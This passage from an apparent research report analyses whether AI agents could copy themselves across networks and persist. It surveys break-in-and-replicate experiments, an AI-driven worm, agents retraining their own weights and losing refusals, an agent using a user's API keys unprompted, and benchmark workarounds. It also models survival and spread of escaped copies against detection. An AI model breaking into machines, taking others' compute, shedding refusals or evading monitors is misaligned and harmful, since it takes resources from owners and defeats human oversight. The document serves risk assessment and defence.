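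Weaver and colleagues observe that, because people write worms, the easiest defence is sometimes to remove their motive for writing them. The same approach could work against people who release agents for profit, but it would not work against an agent that acts on no one's behalf.

Finally, worms are much smaller than AI models. Slammer fitted into a single network packet of 404 bytes, whereas the largest model in Air and colleagues' experiments was roughly 300 million times that size. A shortage of machines that can run such a large model may limit its spread more than the time needed to copy it. Their agents made a copy in 30 to 60 minutes, which is no slower than Mirai's early doubling time, and Mirai reached tens of thousands of devices within a day. But Mirai could run on any of several hundred thousand badly protected cameras and routers, and servers with data-centre chips are much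 scarcer. The small models that Zhou and Freeman expect to run on TV boxes would remove much of this difference in available hardware.

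## How far an agent gets that can copy itself but cannot adapt

A worm of a few hundred bytes almost always copies itself once it has found a vulnerable machine. An AI agent has to move a file many millions of times larger, install the software that runs it and get the new copy to respond, so it can fail at many more steps. Since 2025, researchers have measured how often agents succeed. The success rates also give a rough idea of when copies would multiply and when they would die out.

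### Copying to a machine that is already open

In March 2025, Pan and colleagues published one of the first tests of the whole self-replication process. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested parts of it, such as installing someone else's open-weight model on a new machine, and had concluded that their systems posed little risk. Pan's team asked 32 agents to install running copies of themselves in an empty container, a sealed-off part of a server that behaves like a separate computer. The instructions included the container's passkey, so the agents could log in without breaking in.

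Each agent had ten trials. A trial counted as a success if both the model and its scaffolding were running in the new container and replied to a greeting. Of the 11 agents that succeeded at least once, the best two succeeded in seven trials. One used a model with 123 billion parameters and the other a model with only 32 billion. With so few trials, a result of 70% is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 90%.

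Even this friendly setting required some problem-solving. The researchers had left several necessary packages off the installation list, and the agents had to notice and add them. Some agents shut down other programs that were in their way. An agent with no flexibility would probably have failed, so "cannot adapt" here means only that the agent has no second method once defenders have blocked its first. It can still handle ordinary installation faults.

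### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested agents that started without access to the target machine. Each agent had to break in through a flaw in a web application and then copy itself onto the machine. The researchers tracked eight milestones. The four for the break-in were finding the application, obtaining login details, logging in and gaining full control. The four for the copying were finding the model's files, transferring the weights, starting the model and getting an answer from it.

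All the rates below leave out runs in which the model refused.

| Agent's model | Model it installed | Runs | Gained full control | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 37 | 100% | 16% |
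| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 97% | 81% |

On these targets, breaking in was easier than copying. Opus 4 took control of all 36 machines but left a working model on only two. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, scored much higher only because it did better at the copying stage.

Qwen3.5-122B-A10B failed most often between the two stages. The agent that broke in was supposed to start a second agent to do the copying, but in half of the 30 runs that got that far, it didn't. If this hand-off had always worked and the later steps had succeeded at the same rate, the overall success rate would have been about 38%. A person might therefore double the success rate by writing better scaffolding, without changing the model's weights.

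Opus 4.6 installs Qwen rather than itself, so its 81% rate would apply only to the first step of the spread. Qwen would make all the later copies, at its own lower rate.

### Copies that make further copies

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They saved the state of a machine that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had taken over, started the agent there and gave it a new target with a different flaw. This second hop succeeded in 10 of 114 runs (9%). A third hop succeeded in 6 of 94 (6%), and the difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

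The model's weights were the same, so it had not become worse. The copies gained full control more often than the original had, in 94% of runs at the second hop and 96% at the third. The losses again came during copying, possibly because each agent had to work with the installation the previous one had left behind. The experiment cannot separate this from other differences between the hops.

In most of these runs, the researchers' software started each new attack. When Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had to start its successor's attack itself, it succeeded in 2 of 32 runs, again about 6%.

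In the best-known result, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave it one prompt on the first machine and did not intervene again. It broke into the second machine and installed a copy, which did the same to the third, and the copy there did the same to the fourth. Each break-in used a different flaw. The whole process took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. The last copy was still working when the researchers stopped the experiment.

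The chain is good evidence that copies can keep replicating without help, but weak evidence of how often they would. If each hop worked one time in three, as in the single-hop tests, three in a row would succeed about once in 27 tries. Each copy also had only one target and produced only one successor, so the chain did not branch into a growing population.

### How easy the targets were

The researchers had built the targets themselves, and each contained a single flaw that was easy to exploit. The targets had no web application firewalls, rate limits or intrusion detection. Each application also stored login details for the server it ran on, which real ones rarely do. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less frightening results in a company with even a medium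 level of monitoring.

The prompt also named the machine to attack. Outside a laboratory, an agent would first have to find a reachable server with an exploitable flaw and suitable chips. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test it. In their main experiments, the two "machines" were containers on the same server, so the weights didn't have to cross the internet. Only the four-country chain tested transfer over the internet.

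Some of the researchers' choices made copying harder. They used general-purpose scaffolding and did not train any model for the task, so the same model might do better than 19% with expert help. The 19% figure is also not an estimate of how the model would fare against a defended network.

Later work has not removed these doubts. In Anthropic's October 2026 test on eight simulated household devices, GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete every step. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials, but a critic quoted by Nolan pointed out that the devices required no password.

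### How many attempts a growing population needs

For copies to multiply, the reproduction number, which is the average number of working copies that one copy produces before someone removes it, has to exceed one. For a simple estimate, three quantities are enough:

*R* = *k* × *p* × *s*

Here *k* is the number of machines a copy tries to infect before it is removed, *p* is its chance of infecting a vulnerable machine, and *s* is the share of the machines it tries that are vulnerable. A vulnerable machine has both a flaw the agent can exploit and the hardware to run the agent's model. The estimate assumes that attempts are independent.

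If every machine is vulnerable, a copy with a 19% success rate needs six attempts for growth, because five give a reproduction number of 0.95 and six give 1.14. At 6%, it needs 17. The number of attempts rises quickly as vulnerable machines become scarcer:

| Success rate | Result it comes from | All machines vulnerable | Half vulnerable | One in ten vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | Qwen3.6-27B, first hop | 4 | 7 | 31 |
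| 19% | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, first hop | 6 | 11 | 53 |
| 9% | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, second hop | 12 | 23 | 112 |
| 6% | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, third hop | 17 | 34 | 167 |

These numbers are imprecise. Nine successes in 47 runs are compatible with a true rate between about 10% and 33%, so the six attempts could be anywhere from four to ten. Counting refusals as failures makes an even bigger difference. Qwen refused in 327 of the 421 runs at the third hop, and if each refusal counts as a failed attempt, growth there needs 71 attempts instead of 17. Someone releasing the agent on purpose would probably remove the refusals first.

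A reproduction number slightly above one does not guarantee an outbreak, because the first few copies may all fail by chance. If each copy makes six attempts to replicate, each with a 19% chance of success, a single release would die out about 72% of the time. With 12 attempts per copy, it would die out about 11% of the time.

Suppose each attempt takes an hour and copies try one machine after another without a break. As long as vulnerable machines are plentiful and nobody removes any copies, the population doubles about every four hours at a success rate of 19% and every 12 hours at 6%. Both are slower than Mirai's early growth. But companies take a median of ten days to notice an intruder, and in that time a copy could make 240 attempts. Even at 6%, that gives a reproduction number of about 14 if every machine it tries is vulnerable.

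Most servers on the internet have no chips that could run these models. If one machine in a thousand did, a copy with a 19% success rate on suitable machines would need to try more than 5,000 machines, on average, to succeed once. It could rule out most of them in seconds, but probing thousands of strangers' computers is one of the easier things for defenders to notice.

### What happens when defenders patch the flaw

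An agent that cannot adapt cannot raise *p* or switch to another flaw when defenders fix the one it exploits. Newer models are better at copying themselves. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B produced no working copies in 25 runs, while its successor of the same size produced a working copy in 4 of 31 runs. But copies that are already running keep the model they started with, and their prospects get worse as *s* falls.

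Suppose defenders remove each copy after it has made 12 attempts to replicate. At a success rate of 19%, the reproduction number is 2.28 while every machine is vulnerable. If the owners of half the machines install a patch, it drops to 1.14 and the population still grows. The reproduction number falls below one only when fewer than 44% of the machines remain vulnerable.

Even then, the spread does not stop at once. With 40% of machines still vulnerable, 100 new copies would lead to roughly 1,000 more before the last one disappeared, compared with about 84 if 20% were vulnerable. Patching enough machines to cut the vulnerable share from 40% to 20% would therefore prevent about 900 copies, although the outbreak would eventually end in either case.

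Fast removal also makes patching more effective. If each copy lasts ten days and makes 240 attempts, then even at a 6% success rate, the share of machines that are vulnerable has to fall below about 7% for the spread to shrink. Few patches reach that many machines quickly. Patching a single flaw does end the spread of an agent that cannot adapt, but how soon depends on how thoroughly people patch and how long they leave existing copies running.

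This calculation assumes an agent with only one method of breaking in. The agents that Air and colleagues tested worked out which kind of flaw each application had, and the chain used three kinds. For these agents, *s* would be the share of machines with any flaw they could exploit, so patching one flaw would lower *s* only a little. Guan and colleagues went further and designed a worm to find a new attack for each machine.

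### What kind of danger this would be

At 54 minutes per copy, an agent that can copy itself but cannot adapt could outpace an investigation that takes days, but it would be slower than Slammer, which reached most of its targets within ten minutes. The experiments support this estimate of speed for willing agents on easy targets, but they did not measure how long an agent would take to find its next machine.

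It would also be conspicuous. Air and colleagues list very large file transfers, unusual chip activity, new model-serving programs and network scans as signs it would leave. Sending the 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in half an hour takes a steady 530 megabits per second. Experts interviewed by Live Science expect this to look suspicious on a monitored company network, and Hintze thinks current large models are so big that their secret spread would be easy to detect. But the agent would be least conspicuous in the places where it could run, such as data centres where people move models every day. No one was trying to catch the agents in these experiments, so the results do not show how quickly defenders would recognise one.

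The agent could cause harm by using other people's computing. Each copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needs two chips, which together cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent, so a thousand copies would take $120,000 to $192,000 worth of computing a day from the chips' owners. Every successful run in the break-in experiments involved such theft on a small scale.

There is also evidence that agents can make too many copies without any hostile purpose. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory put agents in a small cluster of machines and told them to keep their own service working under a heavy load. The instructions did not mention copying. Two extra copies were enough, and the Claude models made exactly two in every trial where they had no further restrictions. Qwen-2.5-72b made more than necessary in all ten of its trials, 66 in total. A smaller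 Qwen model expanded the wrong service to ten copies, which used up the cluster's resources without helping the overloaded service.

Some agents copied themselves less often when the researchers clearly told them not to use or interfere with the cluster's resources. The rate fell from 90% of trials to 20% for o4-mini, but only from 100% to 90% for one version of Qwen3-32b. The researchers count all of this as self-replication, which is a broad use of the term, since adding copies is the usual remedy for an overloaded service and the cluster's own software installed them. The results are better evidence of waste and congestion than of a tendency to escape.

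The most serious damage would probably come from a fixed payload, such as a program that encrypts or erases files. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion, even though its accidental kill switch halted it after seven hours. They think worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could have cost on the order of $100 billion. Both worms relied on attack tools developed by the US National Security Agency and leaked in April 2017. These tools worked on very widely used software and did not need anyone to click on anything. Code that relies on one weakness can therefore still spread enormously if the weakness is common enough.

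None of the copying experiments tested a destructive payload. A large language model would be an odd choice for delivering one, because a conventional worm with the same attack tool is smaller and faster, and runs on ordinary machines. If the agent attacks every target in the same way, the model adds little during the attack. It becomes useful afterwards, when it can search the victim's files or run scams from the hijacked machine. The experts who spoke to Live Science were mainly worried about criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks, which may not require the agent to copy itself.

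Finally, some copies could persist after a patch, which stops new infections through the flaw it closes but does not remove an agent already on the machine. Old machines that nobody maintains could keep both the flaw and the copy for years, as happened with Conficker. The evidence for this comes only from the history of malware, since the four-machine chain had run for less than three hours when its makers switched it off.

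## Adapting to countermeasures versus becoming more capable

An agent with only one way of breaking in stops spreading once enough people have patched the flaw it uses. If the agent can find another way in, defenders also have to look for the next flaw, but they can still estimate what it can do because its general ability stays the same. If that ability rises, the agent may start using flaws that it couldn't use a month earlier, and what defenders have learned about it goes out of date.

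Writers on autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) use "adaptation" to mean both getting around countermeasures and becoming more capable. Wijk's definition, for instance, requires an agent to research, experiment and adapt when conditions change, which it might do by trying a different website or by training itself a better model. Two people can therefore agree that an agent adapts well and still disagree about whether defenders could contain it, because one means that it can get around obstacles and the other that it can make itself more capable.

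### What an agent can change, and for how long

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a model plus its scaffolding, and sorts self-improvement methods by which part they update. But scaffolding covers several different things, and an agent can also swap its model for another without training anything. Separating these gives five kinds of change.

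One of Wijk's examples of an obstacle is a new type of captcha, the puzzle websites use to block automated visitors. An agent could respond to it with any of the five.

| What the agent changes | How long the change lasts | Possible response to a new captcha |
|---|---|---|
| Its plan for the current task | Until the task ends | Use a different website |
| Its stored notes | As long as it keeps and consults them | Record which websites use the new puzzle |
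| Its tools and scaffolding | Until someone replaces the code | Rebuild its browsing tool so that a paid service solves the puzzles |
| The model it runs on | As long as it has access to the new model | Switch to a model that can read images |
| The weights of its model | As long as anyone runs the new file | Train the model on the new puzzles |

Most of these responses would not make the agent better at anything else, though a model that can read images would probably help with many tasks. Evaluators can therefore tell whether the agent became more capable only by testing it on unrelated tasks, not by knowing what it altered.

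Wijk also imagines a fault in the scaffolding that shuts the agent down whenever it writes a particular text. The agent could make a note to avoid that text, but a lasting repair requires editing the code, and even then the agent only recovers an ability it had before. Capability growth looks more like one of Wijk's borderline tasks, in which an agent trains LLaMA-7B, a small open-weight model, to handle texts twice as long as it could before. An agent that did this to its own model could use longer documents in every later task.

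A change to an agent's weights can be easier to undo than a change to its notes. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that edits its own weights directly, without training, and completes more tasks in fewer steps as a result. Each edit is explicit, so people can read, test and reverse it. A mistaken note could be much harder to remove if the agent has already passed it to hundreds of copies.

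### Local improvement, persistent adaptation and recursive development

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, distinguish three forms of improvement:

- Local improvement revises what a system does within one episode and keeps nothing afterwards.
- Persistent system adaptation carries changes into later interactions.
- Recursive development modifies the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future changes.

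In the paper's main example, two coding agents find the same way to bypass a permission check. One uses it once and retains nothing. The other stores it as a reusable skill, gets a high score for the task and uses the skill again in later work. A model trained on that work may then inherit the shortcut. Storing the skill makes the second agent more dangerous but hardly more capable.

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) draws a similar line between local and persistent change. Because coding agents routinely modify code and are themselves partly made of code, the paper counts an edit as self-improvement only if it outlasts the current solution and changes how the agent solves later tasks.

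The three forms are easier to tell apart in the notation of Gong and colleagues, who write the state of a system as *S* = (*B*, *A*, *θ*). *B* is the computing it runs on, *A* is everything it stores outside the model, such as memory, skills and tools, and *θ* is the model's weights. An updater *U* proposes changes to this state, and an evaluator *J* guides the choice among them. Local improvement leaves *S* as it was when the task began. Persistent adaptation changes *A* or *θ*. Recursive development changes *U* or *J*, and so affects every later round of changes. None of these changes necessarily makes the system better, because a poor evaluator can select harmful changes.

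Retraining a whole model can therefore be ordinary persistent adaptation if the agent still chooses its changes as before, while a one-line edit to a text file can be recursive development if the file contains the agent's instructions for judging future changes. Gong and colleagues also consider how much of the cycle the system completes without outside intervention, which they call loop closure. They point out that loop closure, persistence and the range of what a system can modify need not increase together, and that none of them is a level of intelligence.

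Few systems change *U* and *J* freely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which can edit its updater, the procedure it uses to modify itself. In the experiments, however, the researchers fixed the tasks, the evaluator and the rule for choosing which versions to build on.

### A worm that adapts with fixed weights

The most detailed evidence on tactical adaptation comes from the AI-driven worm that Guan and colleagues described in June 2026. They used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre chip. They did not alter its weights, so the worm could get past obstacles only through its plans, its notes or the code around the model.

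The researchers built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and connected devices. They planted at least one weakness in each. Some were documented software flaws, including the one WannaCry had exploited. Others were more general, such as default passwords and badly configured services, which differ from one machine to the next and have no ready-made attack. In each of 15 runs, the worm started from a single machine, with no prior knowledge of the network, and ran for seven days without human help.

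| Stage the worm reached | Average number, on a network of 33 machines |
|---|---|
| Correctly identified a weakness | 31.3 |
| Gained full control | 23.1 |
| Started a copy of itself | 20.4 |

On average, it took control of 70% of the network and copied itself to 62%. (The paper gives 73.8% for control, which matches 23.1 out of 31.3, not out of 33.) The copies made further copies for an average of about five generations, and two runs reached a seventh.

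Only 44% of individual attacks ended in full control. In about two-thirds of the failures, the worm had chosen a suitable approach but written faulty code, sometimes with an error as small as a misplaced quotation mark. Repeated attempts by different copies made up for the low success rate. A second attempt helps a traditional worm much less, because the worm repeats the attack that just failed.

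New copies also learned from their parents which targets remained, and any password one copy discovered was available to the others. This weakens the argument that a population with identical weights passes on nothing it learns. The worm had far more information about the network at the end of the week than at the start, although its model had not changed.

Guan and colleagues also tested the worm on three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm could consult published information about the flaws while it worked, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (13 of 27, 15 of 17 and 13 of 23 for the individual flaws). For two of the flaws, a single document of public instructions was enough.

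The model already had the skill to use the information it had lacked. Its success also depended on other people finding the flaws and publishing the instructions. An attacker of this kind could still leave defenders very little time to install a patch.

### How much of this was adaptation to countermeasures

The worm had to cope with 33 widely varying machines, but it had no opponent. The network had no antivirus program or active firewall, and the researchers treated the victim as a passive observer. They never blocked a working method to see whether the worm would find another. The runs make it plausible that it would, especially if each machine had several weaknesses, but they did not test this.

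Security controls inside the machines were the closest thing to an active obstacle. The worm rewrote its own code several times after a failed attempt, in some cases to get past these controls, although nobody had instructed it to improve itself. In those cases the changes to its scaffolding were purely tactical, since a rewrite that gets past one control need not help with anything else. Because the worm rewrote its own code, the researchers could not trust its logs, so they checked each machine independently. They also enforced their safety limits outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not reach them.

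People also supplied part of the worm's flexibility in advance. Guan and colleagues found that the model tended to persist with approaches that could not work, so they wrote scaffolding that made it give up and try something else. The model also had trouble copying itself until they added ready-made tools for that stage. With these tools, it produced a working copy on 88% of the machines it controlled, though it still had to handle cases the tools did not cover. An agent with the same weights but simpler scaffolding would probably have adapted much less well.

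Most of the 20.4 copies were also incomplete. Only five of the 33 machines counted as having a chip that could run the model, and a copy on any other machine had to query a model running elsewhere. Even for those five, the researchers ran the model on a shared pool of chips during the main experiments because they were short of hardware. Few if any of these copies would therefore count as self-copying in the strict sense. In a separate test with real chips attached, the worm installed the model and started a complete copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

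The worm also benefited from a network in which every machine had a weakness and could be reached from every other. In a company network, the few weak machines are harder to find among the many sound ones, and departments are often separated from each other. Even so, the worm needed about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. Defenders looking for it would have had time to act, particularly since it was not designed to hide.

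### An agent that retrained its own model

Unlike Guan and colleagues' worm, an agent in experiments by the AI security company Irregular modified its own weights without being asked to. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes a system in which one open-weight model powered both a coding agent and an application that the agent had to maintain.

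The application translated English into a made-up database language called kelp. At first it got every test question wrong. The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. They did not mention training or replacing the model, but the agent had access to the weights and to tools for training and deploying a new model. It concluded that the shared model was causing the errors, fine-tuned it and installed the result. From then on, both the application and any new instance of the agent would run on the altered model.

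Collins (2026) reported the finding for the technology site TechRadar in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*. The agent trained the model it already had, changing its weights, though "switching" could suggest that it picked a different model from a list.

In Gong and colleagues' terms, this was persistent adaptation. It was probably not capability growth, because learning a fictional query language does little for an agent's ability to do anything else. The distinction is complicated here because the agent was itself the updater *U* and ran on the weights *θ* that it had just changed. A slightly different agent would make any later repair, so a change to *θ* can affect future updates even if the update procedure stays the same.

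Irregular found that agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application's own code offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even without any hint in the task or code, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. This looks like an engineer's choice among available tools, and it is not evidence that the agent wanted to change itself.

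The side effects of self-modification may be more worrying than the repair. Irregular showed that a model updated in this way could absorb sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the source. The update also removed a learned refusal. Losing refusals could matter a good deal in a self-copying agent, because Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused to take part in most of Air and colleagues' runs. An agent that trained away such refusals would produce more copies even if its skill at copying stayed the same.

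Switching to another model takes much less work than training one. Sloan (2026), in *Rifling the drawers*, quotes a user who spent a day testing a program called prime-agent. The program found the keys to the user's OpenRouter and OpenAI accounts and began using them instead of the subscriptions the user had intended. This is one person's complaint, and the program's designers may have built it to detect accounts automatically. But it illustrates how an agent can gain access to other models without anyone deciding that it should.

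An agent that switches to a better model immediately becomes more capable, and stays so for as long as it can use that model. This is capability growth but not recursive self-improvement, because a laboratory built the better model and the agent's capability is limited by the best model it can obtain.

### Where the ceiling is and what moves it

An agent with fixed ability can defeat a single patch by changing tactics, but its ability still limits which flaws it can exploit and which obstacles it can reason its way past.

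Guan and colleagues' results suggest where that ceiling was for one small model. The worm succeeded in 72% of its attempts to gain higher privileges on machines it had already entered, a category made up mostly of well-known Linux flaws. Its success rates for attacks on web applications, attacks on Windows access controls and attacks using stolen passwords were between 34% and 49%. About ten of the 33 machines were still outside its control at the end of an average run. It might have taken some of them with more time, but its spread had slowed by then, partly because the remaining machines were harder to compromise.

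A fixed limit on an agent's capability helps defenders who test their own machines with the same model, and Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm for this purpose. If an organisation repaired every weakness the model could exploit, an agent limited to that model could not spread any further there, however it varied its methods. Dividing a network into sections would also help, because it limits what any copy can reach and does not require defenders to predict the next attack.

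Growth in capability undoes some of this work. The reproduction number from the copying experiments, *R* = *k* × *p* × *s*, gives a rough idea of how much. In Guan and colleagues' runs, 44% of attempts led to control and 88% of those led to a copy, so *p* was about 39%. If each copy makes 12 attempts before someone removes it (*k*), the population grows when more than about 22% of the machines it tries are vulnerable (*s*). If a better model doubled *p*, that threshold would fall to about 11%. The better model would probably raise *s* too, because it could exploit flaws that were too difficult for the old one. These rates come from an undefended network, so only the direction of the effect would carry over to a real one.

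An agent's capability ceiling can rise even when its model's weights stay fixed. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes an agent that edited its own scaffolding. Its score on a sample of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, rose from 17% to 53%, and it also improved on other coding tests. Because programming is a broad skill, this looks like capability growth, even though the model did not change. Gong and colleagues class the change as persistent modification, and would call it recursive development only if it altered how the agent made its later updates.

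Better scaffolding can bring out more of what a model is able to do, but it seems to have limits. *SIA-W*, a system that improves an agent's scaffolding and then trains its weights, gained a further 16 percentage points from the training on a test of classifying criminal charges.

An agent's score can also rise because it has found a way around the test, rather than because it has become more capable. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports a flaw in a type of programming test that the makers of Hyperagents had used. The test withheld the correct solutions but left the project's version history in the agent's workspace, where an agent might recover them. The makers confirmed the flaw and the proposed fix, although the older models in their own experiments may never have exploited it. If an agent did learn to look up the solutions, its evaluators would record the workaround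 as an improvement in programming.

The same researchers tried to run Hyperagents on three open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, but all three produced only empty or broken changes. These were preliminary trials of a single system, but open-weight models are the ones a fugitive agent could most easily take with it. The quickest way for such an agent to become more capable is probably to download a better model when someone releases one. Defenders who had fixed everything the old model could exploit would then need to test their machines again with the new one.

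## Lasting versus multiplying: upkeep, repair and population growth

An escaped agent can switch to a better open-weight model only if it is still running when someone releases one. A single installation could keep working for months, which is persistence in the ordinary sense. Or the agent could keep replacing lost copies with new ones, so that some are always running even though none lasts long. If it adds copies faster than it loses them, the number of running copies grows, which is proliferation.

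An agent that only has to last can remain a single installation, send very little over the network and lie dormant for weeks. One that has to multiply must search for machines, send them large files and use their processors, and each step gives somebody a chance to notice it. RepliBench, a benchmark by Black and colleagues, has separate tests for replicating onto computers and for persisting there for long periods, which are two of its four domains. The models they tested in 2025 could start up rented servers but had trouble setting up agents that would reliably keep running.

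### What breaks in an unattended installation

Five kinds of trouble are likely to reach any agent that runs for long enough:

- Hardware fails, or its owner switches it off. An agent can't replace a broken disk on a rented server, so it has to move to another machine. Even an agent that never wants to be more than one will eventually need to copy itself.
- Credentials expire. Access keys, payment cards and security certificates all have end dates, and a provider may ask for proof of identity before renewing an account.
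- Other people's services change. A website gets a new layout, or a cloud company withdraws the type of server the agent uses.
- Memory fills up. Logs can fill a disk. A language model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a long-running agent has to decide which parts of its history to keep, and may discard the note about where its backup is.
- Errors accumulate. Qu and colleagues point out that agents base each step on their own earlier output, so a small mistake or invention near the start can spread through everything that follows. Such failures may be rare in short tests and still matter a great deal over months.

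Ordinary monitoring software already handles much of this. Accumulated error is different because the faulty part also does the repairs.

### How agents have held up over weeks and months

The best-known long trials come from Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run small businesses. In its Vending-Bench simulation, published in February 2025, an agent ordered stock for a vending machine, set prices and paid a daily fee of $2. The best models made money in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. These failures typically began with a minor error, such as assuming that a delivery had arrived when it hadn't. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its business as closed and, when the daily fee was still charged, tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime.

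Andon Labs found no clear connection between these breakdowns and when the model's memory filled up, so more memory alone would probably not have prevented them. The agents formed a false belief and then kept building on it.

Andon Labs and Anthropic moved the test into a real office in the spring of 2025, where Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop for about a month. It gave customers details of a payment account that did not exist. At the end of March it invented a conversation with a non-existent employee, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods in person wearing a blazer and tie. It returned to normal without help after concluding that the episode had been an April Fool's joke. That explanation was false, so the agent had learned nothing that would prevent a repeat.

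Newer models ran the shop better but still behaved oddly. After a second agent joined as manager, staff sometimes found that the two had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". An agent paying for its own computing would have wasted a night's worth of computing on these messages. By early 2026, the strongest models could run Andon Labs' simulated business for a full year and finish with far more money than they started with, so the collapses of 2025 are a poor guide to what current models can do.

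These trials measure whether an agent stays coherent over time, which is only part of upkeep. People restocked the shelves, and the agents were not responsible for the computers they ran on. The week-long runs of Guan and colleagues' worm were closer to unattended operation, but they involved many copies and repeated attempts, so they show little about how well any one installation maintained itself.

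A simple remedy for accumulated error is to restart the agents at regular intervals. Qu and colleagues mention a project in which Anthropic's agents, with very little human guidance, wrote a 100,000-line compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run). The work took nearly 2,000 sessions. A short program kept starting new ones, so no session had to stay coherent for the whole project. The agents' later changes still often broke working features.

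Zhou and Freeman tested something similar in their October 2026 study of household devices. A Chinese-language account, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), describes the set-up, in which the small model Qwen3.5-9B had to get another small model running on unfamiliar hardware. When an agent got stuck, the researchers' software started a fresh one and gave it the notes and error messages its predecessor had left. The success rate was 45% in the first generation and between 61% and 84% in later ones, with no change to the weights.

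The researchers also gave Qwen a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, as an adviser, but this did not help because Qwen was too confused by the faults to ask useful questions. A small agent may therefore struggle to maintain itself by consulting a better model, since it first has to work out what is wrong. Notes avoid this problem because the new agent receives them without asking. But they can also pass on mistakes, such as a false belief about the agent's payment account, and the new agent then loses the benefit of a fresh start.

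### The chance of lasting a year

Even an agent that is good at repairs may not last long. Suppose an installation has one serious fault a week and the agent repairs 95% of them. To last a year, it needs 52 successful repairs in a row, which has a probability of 0.95^52, or about 7%. Half of such installations would stop within 14 weeks.

Now suppose there are ten copies that fail independently. Each has a 93% chance of failing within the year, so the chance that all ten fail is the product of their individual chances, or about 49%. That leaves a 51% chance that at least one is still running.

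| Share of faults repaired | One copy lasts a year | At least one of ten independent copies does |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 95% | 7% | 51% |
| 99% | 59% | over 99.9% |

The repair rates are assumptions, but the table shows how sensitive survival is to them. An agent would need to fix nearly 99 out of 100 faults to have an even chance of lasting a year by itself, though evaluators might call it reliable at 95.

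Reducing faults helps as much as improving repairs. With one fault a month and the same 95% repair rate, a single copy has a 54% chance of lasting a year. An agent can reduce its faults by doing less, since it no longer has to renew the accounts it closes. A copy stored as a file on a forgotten disk needs almost no upkeep, but it does nothing until someone or something starts it again.

The gain from ten copies depends on their faults being independent, which is doubtful for copies of an AI agent. They may pay with the same card or use the same cloud account. They also run the same model, so they may all misdiagnose a new problem in the same way. If half of all faults are shared, meaning that all ten copies repair the fault or all ten fail, the chance that at least one lasts the year drops from 51% to 25%. If every fault is shared, it drops to 7%, the same as for a single copy.

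Spare copies are much more useful if the survivors can replace the ones that fail. If two copies each have the same weekly fault and 95% repair rate, and a surviving copy always replaces a failed one before the next week's fault, the pair is lost only when both fail in the same week. The chance of that is 1 in 400 each week, so the pair has an 88% chance of lasting a year, compared with 7% for a single copy.

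Copying need not be very reliable for this to work. If the survivor tried to copy itself only once a week and succeeded 19% of the time, as Qwen3.5-122B-A10B did in Air and colleagues' break-in experiments, the pair would still have about a 48% chance of lasting the year. An agent whose goal is to last therefore has good reason to copy itself occasionally, even if a large population is never its goal. Copying does not protect it from a fault that both machines share, such as a provider closing the account that pays for them.

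### Copying puts the copy at risk

These figures leave out the risk that an attempt to copy itself will expose the agent. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of leading someone to find and remove the copy that made the attempt. An agent that makes one attempt a week then faces this risk in addition to a roughly equal weekly risk of a fault it cannot repair. Its own chance of lasting a year falls from 7% to about 0.5%.

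On average, each copy lasts about ten weeks and succeeds in 19% of its weekly attempts to replicate, so it leaves nearly two successors. The population therefore grows, even though hardly any of the copies will last until the end of the year.

If exposure is the only risk, a copy's average number of successors is the chance that an attempt succeeds divided by the chance that it exposes the copy. With a success rate of 19%, the population grows as long as fewer than 19% of attempts expose the copy making them. Better monitoring can therefore stop the growth even if it misses most attempts.

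The choice is harder for an agent with a single installation, which needs a spare in case the machine fails but risks drawing attention to its only copy each time it tries to create one. If the agent has the money, buying a second server from an ordinary cloud company would be much safer than breaking into someone else's.

### New copies have to appear faster than old ones disappear

Qu and colleagues express the condition for a lasting line of copies as a race between two rates:

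λ_spawn > λ_takedown

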